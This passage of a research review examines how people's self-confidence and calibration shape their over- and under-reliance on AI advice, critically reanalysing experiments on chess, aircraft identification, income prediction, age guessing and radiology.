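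That could happen for other reasons. Weak players may be less confident and also have good reason to take suggestions, particularly from an AI that is right 80% of the time. Someone tired of the puzzles may report low confidence and accept the AI's suggestions because that is easier. Players gave each rating before they saw the next puzzle, which helps, but this order does not rule out a lasting difference between players that affects both their confidence and their willingness to take advice.

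A player who loses self-confidence also does not necessarily underestimate herself. If she greatly overrated herself at first, she can lose a good deal of confidence and end up with an accurate view.

The released data may allow a better test, because they include each player's first move and how good it was. On puzzles where a player's first move was good and the AI's was bad, researchers could check whether the player accepts the AI's suggestion more often than usual after their confidence falls. Comparing players with themselves would remove fixed differences in skill, though confidence would still not be randomly assigned.

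### Does confidence in the AI matter too?

Later studies, including one by Chong herself, contradict the finding that confidence in the AI has little influence. In *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, designers with more confidence in the AI accepted more of its input, and those with more confidence in themselves accepted less.

The designers' self-confidence also followed a different pattern from the chess players'. At first, the AI's accuracy did not affect it. When the accuracy changed, the designers' self-confidence fell, even if the AI had improved. If people simply blamed themselves for the AI's errors, a better AI should have made them more confident.

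Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, found that people's confidence in themselves and their confidence in the AI mattered about equally in whether they asked for its advice. They asked 200 Americans to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, and let them ask for a plan written by ChatGPT. Before each event, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. Each additional standard deviation of confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking for its plan by about five, and each additional standard deviation of self-confidence divided them by about five. Among people who asked, the less confident also wrote plans closer to the AI's.

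This is still a correlation, and an event plan has no single right answer to judge confidence against. But Colombatto and colleagues had secretly removed an important step from each AI plan, which gave them a rough test of over-reliance. Participants included the missing step in 30% of the plans they wrote without asking for advice and 15% of those they wrote after asking. Self-confidence did not predict whether they included it. So few plans contained the step that the test could easily have missed a relation, but the result does not support the idea that less confident people are worse at catching an AI's omissions.

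In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose which of 300 people would receive advice. The advice raised people's confidence in themselves as well as in the AI. The chess players lost confidence when a poor AI advised them, but they learned after every puzzle whether their final move was good. Without such feedback, people may take credit for good advice and fail to notice when advice is bad.

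In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants' self-confidence moved toward an AI's stated confidence. They worked alone, then with the AI, which gave its confidence in each prediction, and then alone again. The shift was smaller if they learned whether each answer was right.

If self-confidence controls how much people rely on AI, adjusting it could be valuable. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) estimates that perfect control over people's confidence could improve the performance of people working with AI by 47.6% through less under-reliance and by 51.6% through less over-reliance. The paper acknowledges that perfect control is unrealistic. A more serious problem is that the estimate assumes changing people's confidence would change whether they accept advice, which the chess experiment leaves uncertain.

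Suffel (2025), in *Script and Data*, has released data from an air traffic control task that may help. The experiment varied the AI's errors and separately measured participants' self-confidence, their trust in the AI and how accurate they thought it was.

### Aircraft identification and knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn studied who relies too much on AI in military decisions. Participants judged whether an airplane belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more planes under time limits of seven or ten seconds, with parts of each plane hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which they could follow or ignore.

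Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether it was right. They also randomly varied whether participants read that this adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or was still being tested and trained.

After the task, participants answered questions about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1, based on how much people had heard about AI, whether they had programmed or knowingly used it, and how they did on two quiz questions. The quiz counted for only a fifth of the index because it was so hard that just 25 people got both questions right.

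People with a score of 0 switched their answer about 20% of the time after AI advice. The rate rose to 25% at intermediate scores and fell to 16% at the highest score. Horowitz and Kahn call this a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect. In their account, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little think they understand it and rely on it too much, and people who know a lot see its limits.

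The name "Dunning-Kruger effect" is misleading here, because in the 1999 experiments the least skilled people overestimated themselves most. Horowitz and Kahn's idea comes from later work by Sanchez and Dunning, in which beginners became overconfident after learning a little. Horowitz and Kahn did not ask participants how well they thought they understood AI, so the experiment does not show that people in the middle of the curve were overconfident.

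Knowledge of AI also affects a different part of the decision, the person's estimate of the AI's accuracy. Someone who wrongly thinks they understand AI may overrate its accuracy and follow it too often, whereas overrating their own accuracy at spotting enemy planes would be expected to make them follow it too rarely. A study of one error therefore cannot replace a study of the other.

The curve is weaker than the three percentages make it seem. According to the published coefficients, switching peaks at an index score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. For most participants, the model therefore predicts only that switching rises slightly with knowledge of AI. (The raw averages, which do not adjust for age, education and other differences, peak at around 0.2.) The 16% figure seems to be the model's prediction for a score of 1, but the highest actual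 score was 0.86. At that score the coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as for people who knew nothing about AI.

Some switches are also to right answers, so more switching does not necessarily mean more over-reliance. In an additional analysis of people who had done badly in the practice rounds, Horowitz and Kahn found that only about half of the switches by those who knew least about AI were from a wrong answer to a right one, compared with nearly 70% for those who knew most. This result is more useful than the curve because it suggests that people who know more about AI tend to choose better when to follow it.

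### An accidental test of self-confidence

Horowitz and Kahn also predicted, based partly on the chess experiment, that people with more self-confidence would switch less. They used the number of right answers in the practice rounds to measure confidence instead of asking participants about it, because participants had received feedback and would know roughly how well they had done. Those who got none of the five right switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right.

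Practice scores were largely luck, so it is hard to explain this result solely as better participants keeping their own answers more often, as they should. Participants averaged 2.65 right out of five, when guessing would give an average of 2.5. The standard deviation of the scores was 1.21, and it would have been 1.12 if everyone had guessed. By this estimate, luck accounts for about four-fifths of the variation.

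The feedback therefore made some people look excellent and others hopeless, mostly by chance. Someone with a perfect practice score would probably get only about 60% right on further similar rounds. If people believed their practice scores, the lucky ones overestimated themselves and switched less, while the unlucky ones underestimated themselves and switched more. This new reading of the figures makes the practice scores better evidence that self-estimates affect reliance than the curve that gave the paper its title.

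This evidence is still far from conclusive. Nobody asked participants whether they believed their practice scores, and some of the difference must reflect real skill. The pattern also did not hold for advice from a well-trained human analyst, which people followed about 24% of the time whatever their practice score. People who did well in practice switched less often, but the figures combine right and wrong advice, so they don't show whether these people rejected more right answers.

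### The same task at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the original experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets knew more about AI and got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the others got 52%.

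Kahn and colleagues did not test the curve again. They examined what predicted following wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the plane to check the advice. Cadets were less likely to follow it, but neither knowledge of AI nor practice accuracy had a significant effect once the analysis took the other factors into account. The analysis covered 870 decisions, so it could have missed small effects. Besides the difference in training, far more of the cadets than of the comparison group were men, and the cadets took part three years later, when AI was more familiar.

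They report that cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with an AI, compared with 9.0% for the public, and rejected right advice in 44.4%, compared with 45.1% for the public. They conclude that cadets are less prone to over-reliance but just as prone to under-reliance.

The conclusion about under-reliance may result from how rounds were counted. The figures for cadets cover 516 rounds, which is about the total number of easier rounds they would have had with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds where a cadet and the AI agreed from the start. In those rounds, a cadet who was already right had no reason to switch, but keeping the answer would have counted as rejecting correct advice.

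A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the advice was right in half of the 516 rounds, and the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, they would have agreed with right advice from the start about 199 times and disagreed about 59 times. Only about 30 of the 229 rejections the paper counts would then be real, so the cadets would have refused right advice in about half of the disagreements. The same calculation for the public gives about four-fifths.

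The time limits probably made first answers less accurate than in practice, so the true figure for cadets may be higher than half. The two groups could easily differ in under-reliance even though the published percentages are almost identical.

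## Predicting incomes: what happened when people's confidence was corrected

Chong's chess players and Horowitz and Kahn's plane spotters became more or less confident as a by-product of the task. Ma and colleagues set out to correct people's confidence and then see how they used advice. In three studies, people guessed whether a stranger earned more than $50,000 a year. In the third, some were randomly chosen to first learn how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The tutorial on logic questions was meant to correct people's estimates of their accuracy over a whole batch of answers. Ma and colleagues consider that too coarse, because people decide whether to follow each piece of advice separately.

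### Sorting answers by confidence and correctness

Their scheme sorts each first answer into one of four cases, by whether it was right and whether the person's confidence in it was high or low. Because there are only two possible answers, when the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right.

| Confidence in first answer | First answer | AI's advice | What the confidence encourages |
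|---|---|---|---|
| High | Right | Wrong | Rejecting wrong advice |
| High | Wrong | Right | Rejecting right advice |
| Low | Right | Wrong | Accepting wrong advice |
| Low | Wrong | Right | Accepting right advice |

Ma and colleagues call a person's confidence mismatched when it is high in a wrong answer or low in a right one. They expect mismatched confidence to lead to more wrong final answers.

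To score calibration over a whole set of answers, they use expected calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy in each confidence bin:

expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here is the calculation for someone who gives ten answers.

| Average confidence in bin | Answers | Right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
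|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 4 | 3 (75%) | 20 points | 8 points |
| 75% | 4 | 2 (50%) | 25 points | 10 points |
| 95% | 2 | 1 (50%) | 45 points | 9 points |

The last column adds up to 27 points, usually written as 0.27. Net confidence is only +11 points (71% average confidence minus 60% accuracy) because opposite errors cancel.

Each participant in Ma and colleagues' main tasks gave 20 answers, which is too few to measure expected calibration error reliably. If a perfectly calibrated person's 20 answers were spread evenly over five bins, each bin would hold only four, and chance alone would produce an error of about 0.16 on average.

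### Does poor calibration go with poor use of advice?

In the first study, 94 people saw 20 profiles from a public dataset. Each profile listed eight facts, such as age, occupation, education and weekly working hours. Participants chose an answer, rated their confidence on a slider from 50% to 100%, saw the AI's answer, and made a final choice. Fifty participants also saw the AI's confidence.

The researchers chose the profiles so that the AI's confidence would be well calibrated. Its confidence averaged about 60% on ten profiles, of which it got six right, and about 90% on the other ten, of which it got nine right. Its overall accuracy was 75%.

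When people disagreed with the AI, their final answers were wrong more often if their confidence was mismatched, meaning they were confident in a wrong initial answer or unsure of a right one. This would happen if people switched to the AI's answer less when they were confident, but it could also happen if confidence had no effect on switching. Suppose people disagree with the AI 100 times and are initially wrong in 60 of those cases. They are highly confident 70% of the time, whether right or wrong, and they switch a quarter of the time, whether confident or not. Their final answers will be wrong in 64% of the mismatched cases and 45% of the matched ones. The mismatched rate is higher because most of those cases start with a confident wrong answer, and people who rarely switch keep most of their wrong answers.

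How much this contributed depends on the threshold between high and low confidence. Cau and Spano (2025) note in *Beyond Awareness*, a follow-up using the same task, that Ma and colleagues give no specific threshold for people's confidence.

People with higher calibration error under-relied on the AI more (a correlation of 0.404) and also over-relied on it more (0.343). Ma and colleagues interpret this as suggesting that better calibration could improve reliance, though they warn that correlation is not causation.

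Low accuracy alone could produce both correlations. Suppose two people are 80% sure of every answer and never change an answer after seeing the AI's advice. The first gets 16 of the 20 right and the second gets 12, and each is as accurate when the AI is right as when it is wrong.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.20 |
| Under-reliance: wrong final answers where the AI was right | 3 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
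| Over-reliance: wrong final answers where the AI was wrong | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The second person scores worse on all three measures, although both ignored the advice completely, because the formulas also count people's own errors.

The correlation with over-reliance also fits this explanation better than the idea that overconfident people stick to their answers. People who stick to their answers reject wrong advice as well as right advice, so they should over-rely less. Underconfident people could over-rely more, but they seem to be rare on this task. When Cau and Spano gave 128 people the same kind of profiles without an AI, 116 had an average confidence more than 5 points above their accuracy, and only one was more than 5 points below. People who are overconfident on average can still doubt some of their right answers, so underconfidence may play some part. Comparing people whose first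 answers were equally accurate would help show how much.

### Three ways to correct confidence

The second study tested three methods of correcting confidence, without any AI advice. Ma and colleagues randomly assigned each of the 241 participants to one of the methods or to a control group. Everyone first judged ten profiles in the ordinary way and then judged 20 more.

Before rating their confidence, people in one group had to name features of the profile that pointed to the other answer and give the most likely reason they might be wrong.

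Another group had an account of 200 coins, worth $1, and could bet up to 10 on each answer. They did not see their balance change, since that would have revealed the right answers.

The feedback group judged 20 extra profiles before the main task. After each one, they saw the right answer and whether their confidence had been too high, too low or about right. After all 20, they saw their accuracy beside their average confidence, and a chart comparing the two at different levels of confidence. They received no feedback during the main task.

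| Compared with the control group | Calibration error | Accuracy | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking of the opposite | Lower | Higher | More mental effort and a more complex task |
| Betting | No significant difference | Higher | No worse experience, but needs stakes that suit the task |
| Feedback | Lower | Higher | No worse experience, but takes time and needs cases with known answers |

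People who thought of the opposite also tended to like the process less. Ma and colleagues chose feedback for the third study because it improved calibration without making the experience worse.

They suggest that betting failed to improve calibration because losing coins did not matter enough to people. The maximum bet was worth only 5 cents. The rules also gave people no reason to bet in proportion to their confidence. Someone who is 60% sure of an answer gains 2 coins on average by betting 10, and 1 coin by betting 5. To win the most coins, people should therefore bet the maximum on every answer they think is more likely right than wrong. Rules that reward people for accurately reporting how sure they are might work better.

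All three methods raised accuracy, including the two that did not reveal any right answers. Ma and colleagues think the methods made people consider each case more carefully. The higher accuracy complicates the calibration results, because when an overconfident person becomes more accurate, their calibration error falls even if their confidence stays the same.

The control group had the worst calibration, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than did the feedback group or the people who thought of the opposite. Both of those groups had reason to doubt themselves, because the feedback group had just seen a record of their mismatches and the others had listed reasons they might be wrong for 20 profiles. People who have never had their confidence checked may therefore be the least likely to ask for a correction.

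### Correcting confidence before giving advice

In the third study, Ma and colleagues randomly assigned people either to receive the feedback session or to go straight to the main task after a short demonstration. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 57 people with feedback and 60 without. Both groups answered 20 questions with advice from an AI that showed its confidence.

| Measure | People who received feedback, compared with those who did not |
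|---|---|
| Calibration error of first answers | Lower |
| Accuracy of first answers | Higher |
| Accuracy of final answers | Higher |
| Agreement with the AI, and switching to its answer | No significant difference |
| Following whichever of the two was more confident in a disagreement | More often |
| Under-reliance | Lower |
| Over-reliance | No significant difference |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | No significant difference |

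Random assignment makes this a much better test than the first study. The feedback caused higher final accuracy, and only the group that received it beat the AI. But that group was already right on 78% of its first answers, three points above the AI, and its final answers were not significantly better than its first. Most of its advantage seems to have existed before it saw any advice.

The feedback session also gave people practice at predicting incomes, since they judged 20 profiles and saw the right answers. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the method for training. They tried to keep their cases representative of the dataset, in which most people earned no more than $50,000, so practice may simply have taught people to answer "no more than $50,000" more often.

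Better first answers could also explain the fall in under-reliance. Suppose the people without feedback got 70% of their first answers right, and that each group's first answers were equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong. Suppose also that both groups switched in 27% of disagreements, the rate Ma and colleagues report for people who received feedback.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
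|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 70% | 78% |
| Under-reliance | 22% | 16% |
| Over-reliance | 49% | 43% |

In this example, which is not from the paper, both kinds of misuse fall by 6 points even though the two groups treat advice in the same way. The fall in over-reliance would be harder to detect because the AI was wrong on only 5 of each person's 20 profiles. A study of this size could therefore easily find a significant drop in under-reliance but not in over-reliance, as this one did.

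The pattern of errors is better evidence that the feedback changed how people used the advice. The feedback reduced errors when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but increased them when the AI was confident and wrong or unsure and right. Greater skill alone should have reduced errors in both situations. People who had learned to follow whoever was more confident would make fewer errors when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy and more when it didn't, as happened here.

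Ma and colleagues expect the benefits to outweigh the harm if an AI is well calibrated. In the set of 20 profiles they describe, the AI was right with high confidence on nine and wrong with low confidence on four, so its confidence was a good guide on 13. Its confidence was misleading on the other seven, almost always because it was low when the AI was right. Even with a well-calibrated AI, following whichever is more confident, the person or the AI, can therefore go wrong quite often.

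It is still uncertain whether people followed the more confident party more often because they judged their own accuracy better. The feedback session also showed them how a confidence percentage can match a success rate, which could have made them take the AI's percentages more seriously. The measure also depends on people's ratings of their own confidence, so it can change even if their choices don't. A participant who keeps her answer against an AI that reports 80% confidence counts as following the more confident party if she rates her own confidence at 85%, but not if she rates it at 75%.

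A study could separate these explanations by adding a group of people who practice on the same 20 profiles and see the right answers, but receive no labels or charts about their confidence. Comparing them with the full feedback group would show what correcting people's confidence added beyond practice alone.

### Later attempts to change self-confidence

Few researchers have tried this approach. Colombatto and colleagues call correcting self-confidence a relatively underexplored way to improve reliance on AI.

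In their second study, Cau and Spano had 159 people judge 20 profiles with feedback modelled on Ma and colleagues' method, then told each person whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They randomly assigned people to judge 20 more profiles without an AI, with AI advice after a first answer, or with AI advice adapted to their calibration. Everyone received feedback, so the study cannot show how feedback affects reliance, but it does show whether people did better on their own afterward.

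The 53 people without an AI did not improve after the feedback. They scored 62.3% during the feedback phase and 60.4% afterward, and their calibration error stayed at 0.19. (Elsewhere the paper gives a higher error for the later phase, but it also reports no improvement for this group.) At first 42 of them were overconfident, and 44 were after receiving feedback about their overconfidence.

This does not directly contradict Ma and colleagues, who compared people with and without feedback. In Cau and Spano's study, people may have learned something during the feedback phase that raised both scores. The cases also differed, because Cau and Spano chose ten people above the $50,000 line and ten below it for each phase, so always giving the more common answer would not have helped. That may partly explain why their participants scored so much lower than Ma and colleagues' feedback group. Still,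 the result suggests that telling people they are overconfident may not make them less so.

People who received advice after their first answers did better, scoring 70.3% with a calibration error of 0.09. But most of them were following the AI. The 49 who had been overconfident in the feedback phase gave final answers that matched the AI's 88% of the time, and they switched in 59% of disagreements. They would have scored 75% by copying it throughout. Seeing the advice reduced the calibration error of their answers from 0.16 to 0.09, probably because they took on the AI's well-calibrated confidence along with its answers. *As Confidence Aligns* found that such a shift improves calibration in people who are overconfident and more confident than the AI, but can worsen it in others.

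Adapting the advice brought no further gain. Cau and Spano had designed different kinds of help for different combinations of confidence and accuracy, but 46 of the 53 people in this group were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so nearly everyone received the same kind. They saw the AI's answer immediately for profiles where it was confident and answered first for the others. The group scored 67.1%, not significantly different from the group with ordinary advice.

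Cau and Spano also found that people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking expected higher scores than other participants did, although they were no more accurate. They call this the Dunning-Kruger effect, although that term usually refers to low skill rather than a personality trait. These people did not differ significantly from others in under-reliance or over-reliance, but the comparison covered only 95 people, so it could have missed a modest difference.

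Sieck and Arkes had also found overconfidence hard to correct, in experiments published in 2005. Participants used five facts about a prospective juror to judge whether that person favored physician-assisted suicide. They could consult a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did, and they were right less often than the equation. In two experiments, neither telling people the right answers nor giving them feedback on their calibration reduced their overconfidence. In a third, stronger calibration feedback reduced it, and people then relied more on the equation and judged more accurately.

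The third experiment gives some of the most direct support for the idea that overestimating oneself leads to under-reliance, because people used good advice more when their overconfidence fell. But it has the same weakness as Ma and colleagues' study, since the feedback may also have taught people the task or made them more interested in any help available.

People may use advice better when they know both their own accuracy and the adviser's. In three experiments reported in *Adapting to the algorithm*, participants learned how accurate an algorithm was and saw summaries of their own results. They mostly ignored the algorithm when the task was easy and relied on it when the task was hard, as the deferral rule recommends. However, Zonca and colleagues' participants also knew both figures and still gave good advice too little weight.

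*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes another experiment, which shifted people's confidence by changing the tone of what they read. The 121 participants read short summaries of companies' calls with investors and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall. They answered on a slider from −100 to 100, and the researchers used the distance from zero as the measure of self-confidence. Participants then saw an AI's prediction and answered again. The table shows how often they switched to the AI's prediction when their first answer had differed from it.

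| | High self-confidence | Low self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 27.9% | 41.2% |
| The AI was wrong | 20.9% | 43.2% |

Confident people rejected more correct advice, and unconfident people accepted more wrong advice, as Ma and colleagues' scheme predicts. This comparison avoids the problem with their error rates because it separates correct first answers from wrong ones. But part of the relation comes from how the slider works, since someone who moves 30 points toward the AI's answer changes sides only if they started within 30 points of zero.

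The paper's estimated gains of 47.6% and 51.6% come from these four figures. The gains are relative changes in how often people accept advice, not in how often they are right. To achieve both, someone would have to know when the AI was right, then lower people's confidence only in those cases and raise it only when the AI was wrong. If the figures reflected cause and effect, making all the confident people less confident would raise their acceptance of right advice by 13 percentage points and of wrong advice by 22.

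The researchers wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of each summary with the same facts, and randomly chose which one each person read. People were more confident after reading a positive or negative version than a neutral one. If self-confidence affects reliance, they should also have accepted less of the AI's advice after those versions, but the paper does not report whether they did. This comparison would be a fairly direct test, because people learned nothing from the tone about their own accuracy or the AI's. However, the tone could also have changed which way they predicted the price would move, and so how often they disagreed with the AI.

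## Guessing ages and reading X-rays: who gains from AI help

Attempts to correct people's confidence often changed something else too, such as their skill at the task. Caplin and colleagues instead measured how well people judged their own accuracy, without trying to change their confidence. They then gave AI help to a random group and checked whether it did more for people who judged their accuracy well. They released the study as a working paper in 2024, and *Management Science* later published it as *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have since looked for the same pattern among radiologists.

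### Is this person over 21?

The participants were 732 Americans recruited online. Each looked at 160 photographs of faces, half of them of people over 21, and used a slider to give the probability, from 0 to 100, that the person was over 21. An answer above 50 counted as "over 21". A participant's confidence was the probability they gave to the answer they chose, so a slider at 20 meant 80% confidence that the person was under 21. Honest answers gave participants the best chance of a $5 bonus. Participants weren't told which answers were right during the task.

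Caplin and colleagues randomly chose 493 participants to receive AI help on 80 of the photographs. The other 239 judged all 160 alone. The AI was an image model that gave a percentage for each face, and the researchers told participants that these percentages were calibrated. The AI was right on about 76% of the 80 photographs, according to response counts in the online appendix, and did better than about 94% of people working alone.

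Participants saw the AI's percentage while making up their minds, as people usually do outside the laboratory, rather than answering alone first as in the standard experiment. Without a first answer, the researchers could not tell whether a person had rejected the advice on a particular photograph, so they had to compare people who had help with people who did not.

The researchers measured ability and calibration on the other 80 photographs, where everyone worked alone. Suppose a woman who normally gets 65% right has bad luck and gets only 58% of these right. She will look less able and more overconfident than she is. If the researchers calculated her gain from the AI by subtracting this 58% from her score with help, the gain would also look 7 points too large. They measured the AI's effect on different photographs, so her bad luck on these 80 would not inflate her gain. This avoids the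 shared-score problem in the experiment with logic questions.

Among people working alone, 79.5% were overconfident, and net confidence across the whole group averaged +10.6 points. The faces were deliberately difficult to judge. The people pictured were 16 to 19 or 23 to 26 years old, and the researchers used two pilot studies to remove photographs that were too easy or too hard. People would probably have been less overconfident on easier faces, judging by Moore and Healy's quizzes.

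### Who gained the most

People working alone got 65.5% of the photographs right, and AI help added 6.9 percentage points. People with help still scored about 4 points below the AI, and 68% of them would have done better by copying its answer every time.

To find out who gained most, Caplin and colleagues fitted this equation:

accuracy = a + b × ability + c × calibration + AI × (d + e × ability + f × calibration)

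Here AI is 1 for people who had help and 0 for everyone else, and accuracy is the share of correct answers on the 80 photographs where the first group could get help. Ability and calibration are measured in standard deviations from the average. The term f measures how much more a well-calibrated person gains from the AI than an equally able person with worse calibration.

People one standard deviation better calibrated than average gained about 1.4 points more from AI help, a fifth of the average gain (the estimate of f was 1.35, with a standard error of 0.54). More able people gained less (the estimate of e was −2.16). Without AI, calibration made almost no difference to accuracy (c was 0.19).

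The table gives the gains that these estimates imply for people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait.

| | Poor calibration | Good calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 7.0 points | 9.7 points |
| High ability | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |

People who were bad at guessing ages and knew it gained the most from AI help. Skilled people who misjudged their own accuracy gained the least, but this estimate is less certain than it looks because skilled people tended to judge their accuracy well, so few were in this group.

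### Confident people made less use of the AI

Calibration does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so these results do not show whether overconfident people reject correct advice or underconfident people accept wrong advice. In the online appendix, Caplin and colleagues tested both ideas by replacing calibration with net confidence and analyzing the photographs the AI got right separately from those it got wrong.

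When the AI was right, its help raised accuracy by 13.6 points, but this gain shrank by 2.5 points for each standard deviation of extra net confidence (standard error 0.75). When the AI was wrong, its help lowered accuracy by 17.4 points, but this loss shrank by 1.9 points for each standard deviation of extra net confidence (standard error 1.34). More confident people therefore gained less from correct advice, and less confident people seem to have lost more from wrong advice, though only the first of these differences is statistically significant.

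These figures also allow a rough estimate of how often people took the advice. People working alone were wrong on 30% of the photographs that the AI got right. If help raised accuracy there by 13.6 points, people took right advice in about 45% of the cases where they would otherwise have been wrong. The same calculation for wrong advice gives 33%. (Neither figure is in the paper, and both assume that seeing the AI's answer never pushed anyone away from it.)

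| Net confidence | Right advice taken | Wrong advice taken |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 54% | 36% |
| Average | 45% | 33% |
| One standard deviation above average | 37% | 29% |

Confident people took less of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. This did them more harm than good because the AI was right about three times as often as it was wrong.

The analysis compares people with the same measured accuracy, so any difference in net confidence between them must be a difference in confidence. This makes the comparison fairer than sorting people into overestimators and underestimators. Among people who scored the same on their own, the more confident ones made less use of the AI on other photographs.

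The evidence about underestimation is much weaker because only about a fifth of people were not overconfident and the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the photographs. If net confidence followed a bell curve, its standard deviation was about 13 points, and someone one standard deviation below average was underconfident by just 2 points, so the "less confident" people in this analysis were mostly close to calibrated.

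For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether people benefited from being well calibrated or just from being less confident. Almost everyone in the group was overconfident, so less confident people were usually better calibrated too. Caplin and colleagues estimated the effects of overconfidence and underconfidence separately and found no significant difference, but they had too few underconfident people for a useful test. The two estimates for right and wrong advice suggest that lower confidence would help with any AI that was right more than about 43% of the time, if people treated a worse AI the same way. On a question with two answers, that includes every AI that does better than chance. Someone who badly underrated themselves might therefore have done very well in this experiment, since only a few participants were more accurate than the AI.

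### Ruling out luck

Using separate photographs does not remove every effect of luck. Suppose two people both get 65% right on their own, and one of them is more confident. She may be the better judge and have had an unlucky run. Better judges gain less from the AI, so her smaller gain would come from her skill, but in the analysis it would look like an effect of overconfidence.

If that were happening, confident people working without AI would also do better on new photographs than their earlier scores suggested. Caplin and colleagues could check this because 239 people never had help. Judging by the estimates for ability, one standard deviation of better calibration would have to go with roughly 2.5 points lower accuracy in that group to produce the whole 1.35-point effect. Instead, it went with 0.19 points higher accuracy, which is indistinguishable from zero.

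They also corrected for luck directly, much as Feld and colleagues did with exam grades. They split each person's 80 unaided photographs into two random halves, used one half to correct the measurements from the other, and repeated this with 10,000 different splits. The estimate of the calibration effect rose from 1.35 to 1.84 points and became less precise (standard error 0.84), but it was still significant.

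A third check measured ability and calibration differently. The researchers measured ability as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen face over 21 as more likely to be over 21 than a randomly chosen face under 21. This uses the exact slider position instead of just which side of 50 it falls on. For calibration, they estimated how much each person's percentages needed stretching or shrinking to match the facts. With these measures, calibration mattered nearly as much as ability, so the result is unlikely to be due to luck.

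### A simulated effect on inequality

The people with the most to gain from AI were also among the worst calibrated, so Caplin and colleagues estimated how much more AI would narrow the gap between strong and weak performers if everyone judged their own accuracy correctly. They used their equation to predict each person's accuracy and measured the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles (the interquartile range). Then they repeated the calculation with everyone's net confidence set to zero.

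| Interquartile range, in percentage points | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People as they were | 5.84 | 3.86 |
| Everyone perfectly calibrated | 5.80 | 2.30 |

AI help narrowed the gap by 34%, and would have narrowed it by 61% if people had been perfectly calibrated. Without AI, calibration makes almost no difference, as one would expect, because knowing how often you misjudge people's ages does not help you judge them better.

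The 34% largely reflects the effect of randomly assigning AI help, but the 61% also depends on the simulation's assumption that overconfident people, if they became calibrated, would gain as much from the AI as equally able people who were already calibrated. The experiment could not test this assumption because nobody in it became calibrated.

The shared-score problem also applies here, though less severely. Ability and calibration came from the same 80 unaided answers, so people who were unlucky on them looked both less able and more overconfident. For someone who gets about two-thirds of such photographs right, luck alone would typically move the score by about 5 percentage points from one set of 80 to another. Part of the link between low ability and poor calibration, which drives the extra narrowing, therefore reflects luck on those answers.

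### Radiologists with an AI better than most of them

Guessing ages takes no training, and mistakes have little consequence for participants. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 professional radiologists diagnosing chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability that each of several problems was present. Sometimes they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both.

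X-rays don't come with correct answers to check against, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to read every case and averaged the probabilities they gave. Accuracy in this study means agreement with these specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Showing them the clinical history, which the AI never saw, did improve them. The radiologists' probability estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's predictions when they could see them, so they had not ignored the AI.

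Agarwal and colleagues found that AI help improved radiologists' diagnoses when the AI was confident that a problem was absent, and worsened them when the AI was unsure. Help also seemed to benefit radiologists who were unsure on their own and to harm those who were confident that a problem was absent. This second pattern is harder to interpret because the researchers sorted cases by what a radiologist had said without AI, and regression to the mean could produce something similar. A radiologist who was very sure on one reading would probably be a little less sure on another, with or without AI, and since most problems are absent, this would usually make the answer less accurate.

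To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, the researchers fitted a model of how people combine two opinions. It uses the logarithm of the odds, where a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. An ideal decision-maker would add the new evidence from the AI to their own view, giving full weight to both. The model that fitted best was

log odds with AI = 0.26 × AI evidence + 0.88 × own log odds

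so the radiologists kept most of their own view and gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight they should have.

They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain problem. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%, while the AI, responding to the same shadow, puts it at 30%. Taken alone, the AI's 30% is evidence for the problem, because it is well above 10%. But the radiologist has already counted the shadow. With the weights above, the radiologist's estimate would rise to about 50%, further from the AI's figure than before. (The percentages are invented, but the experiment showed the same kind of mistake when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%.)

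People who overrate themselves would be expected to give the AI too little weight. However, Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that this error alone can make the AI's help less useful but cannot leave someone worse off than without it, because every decision they change is one they should change. The harm came from counting the same evidence twice. Overestimating one's own accuracy may therefore help explain why the radiologists gained too little from good predictions, but not why some predictions made them do worse. The pattern of help and harm also remained after the researchers calibrated each radiologist's probabilities.

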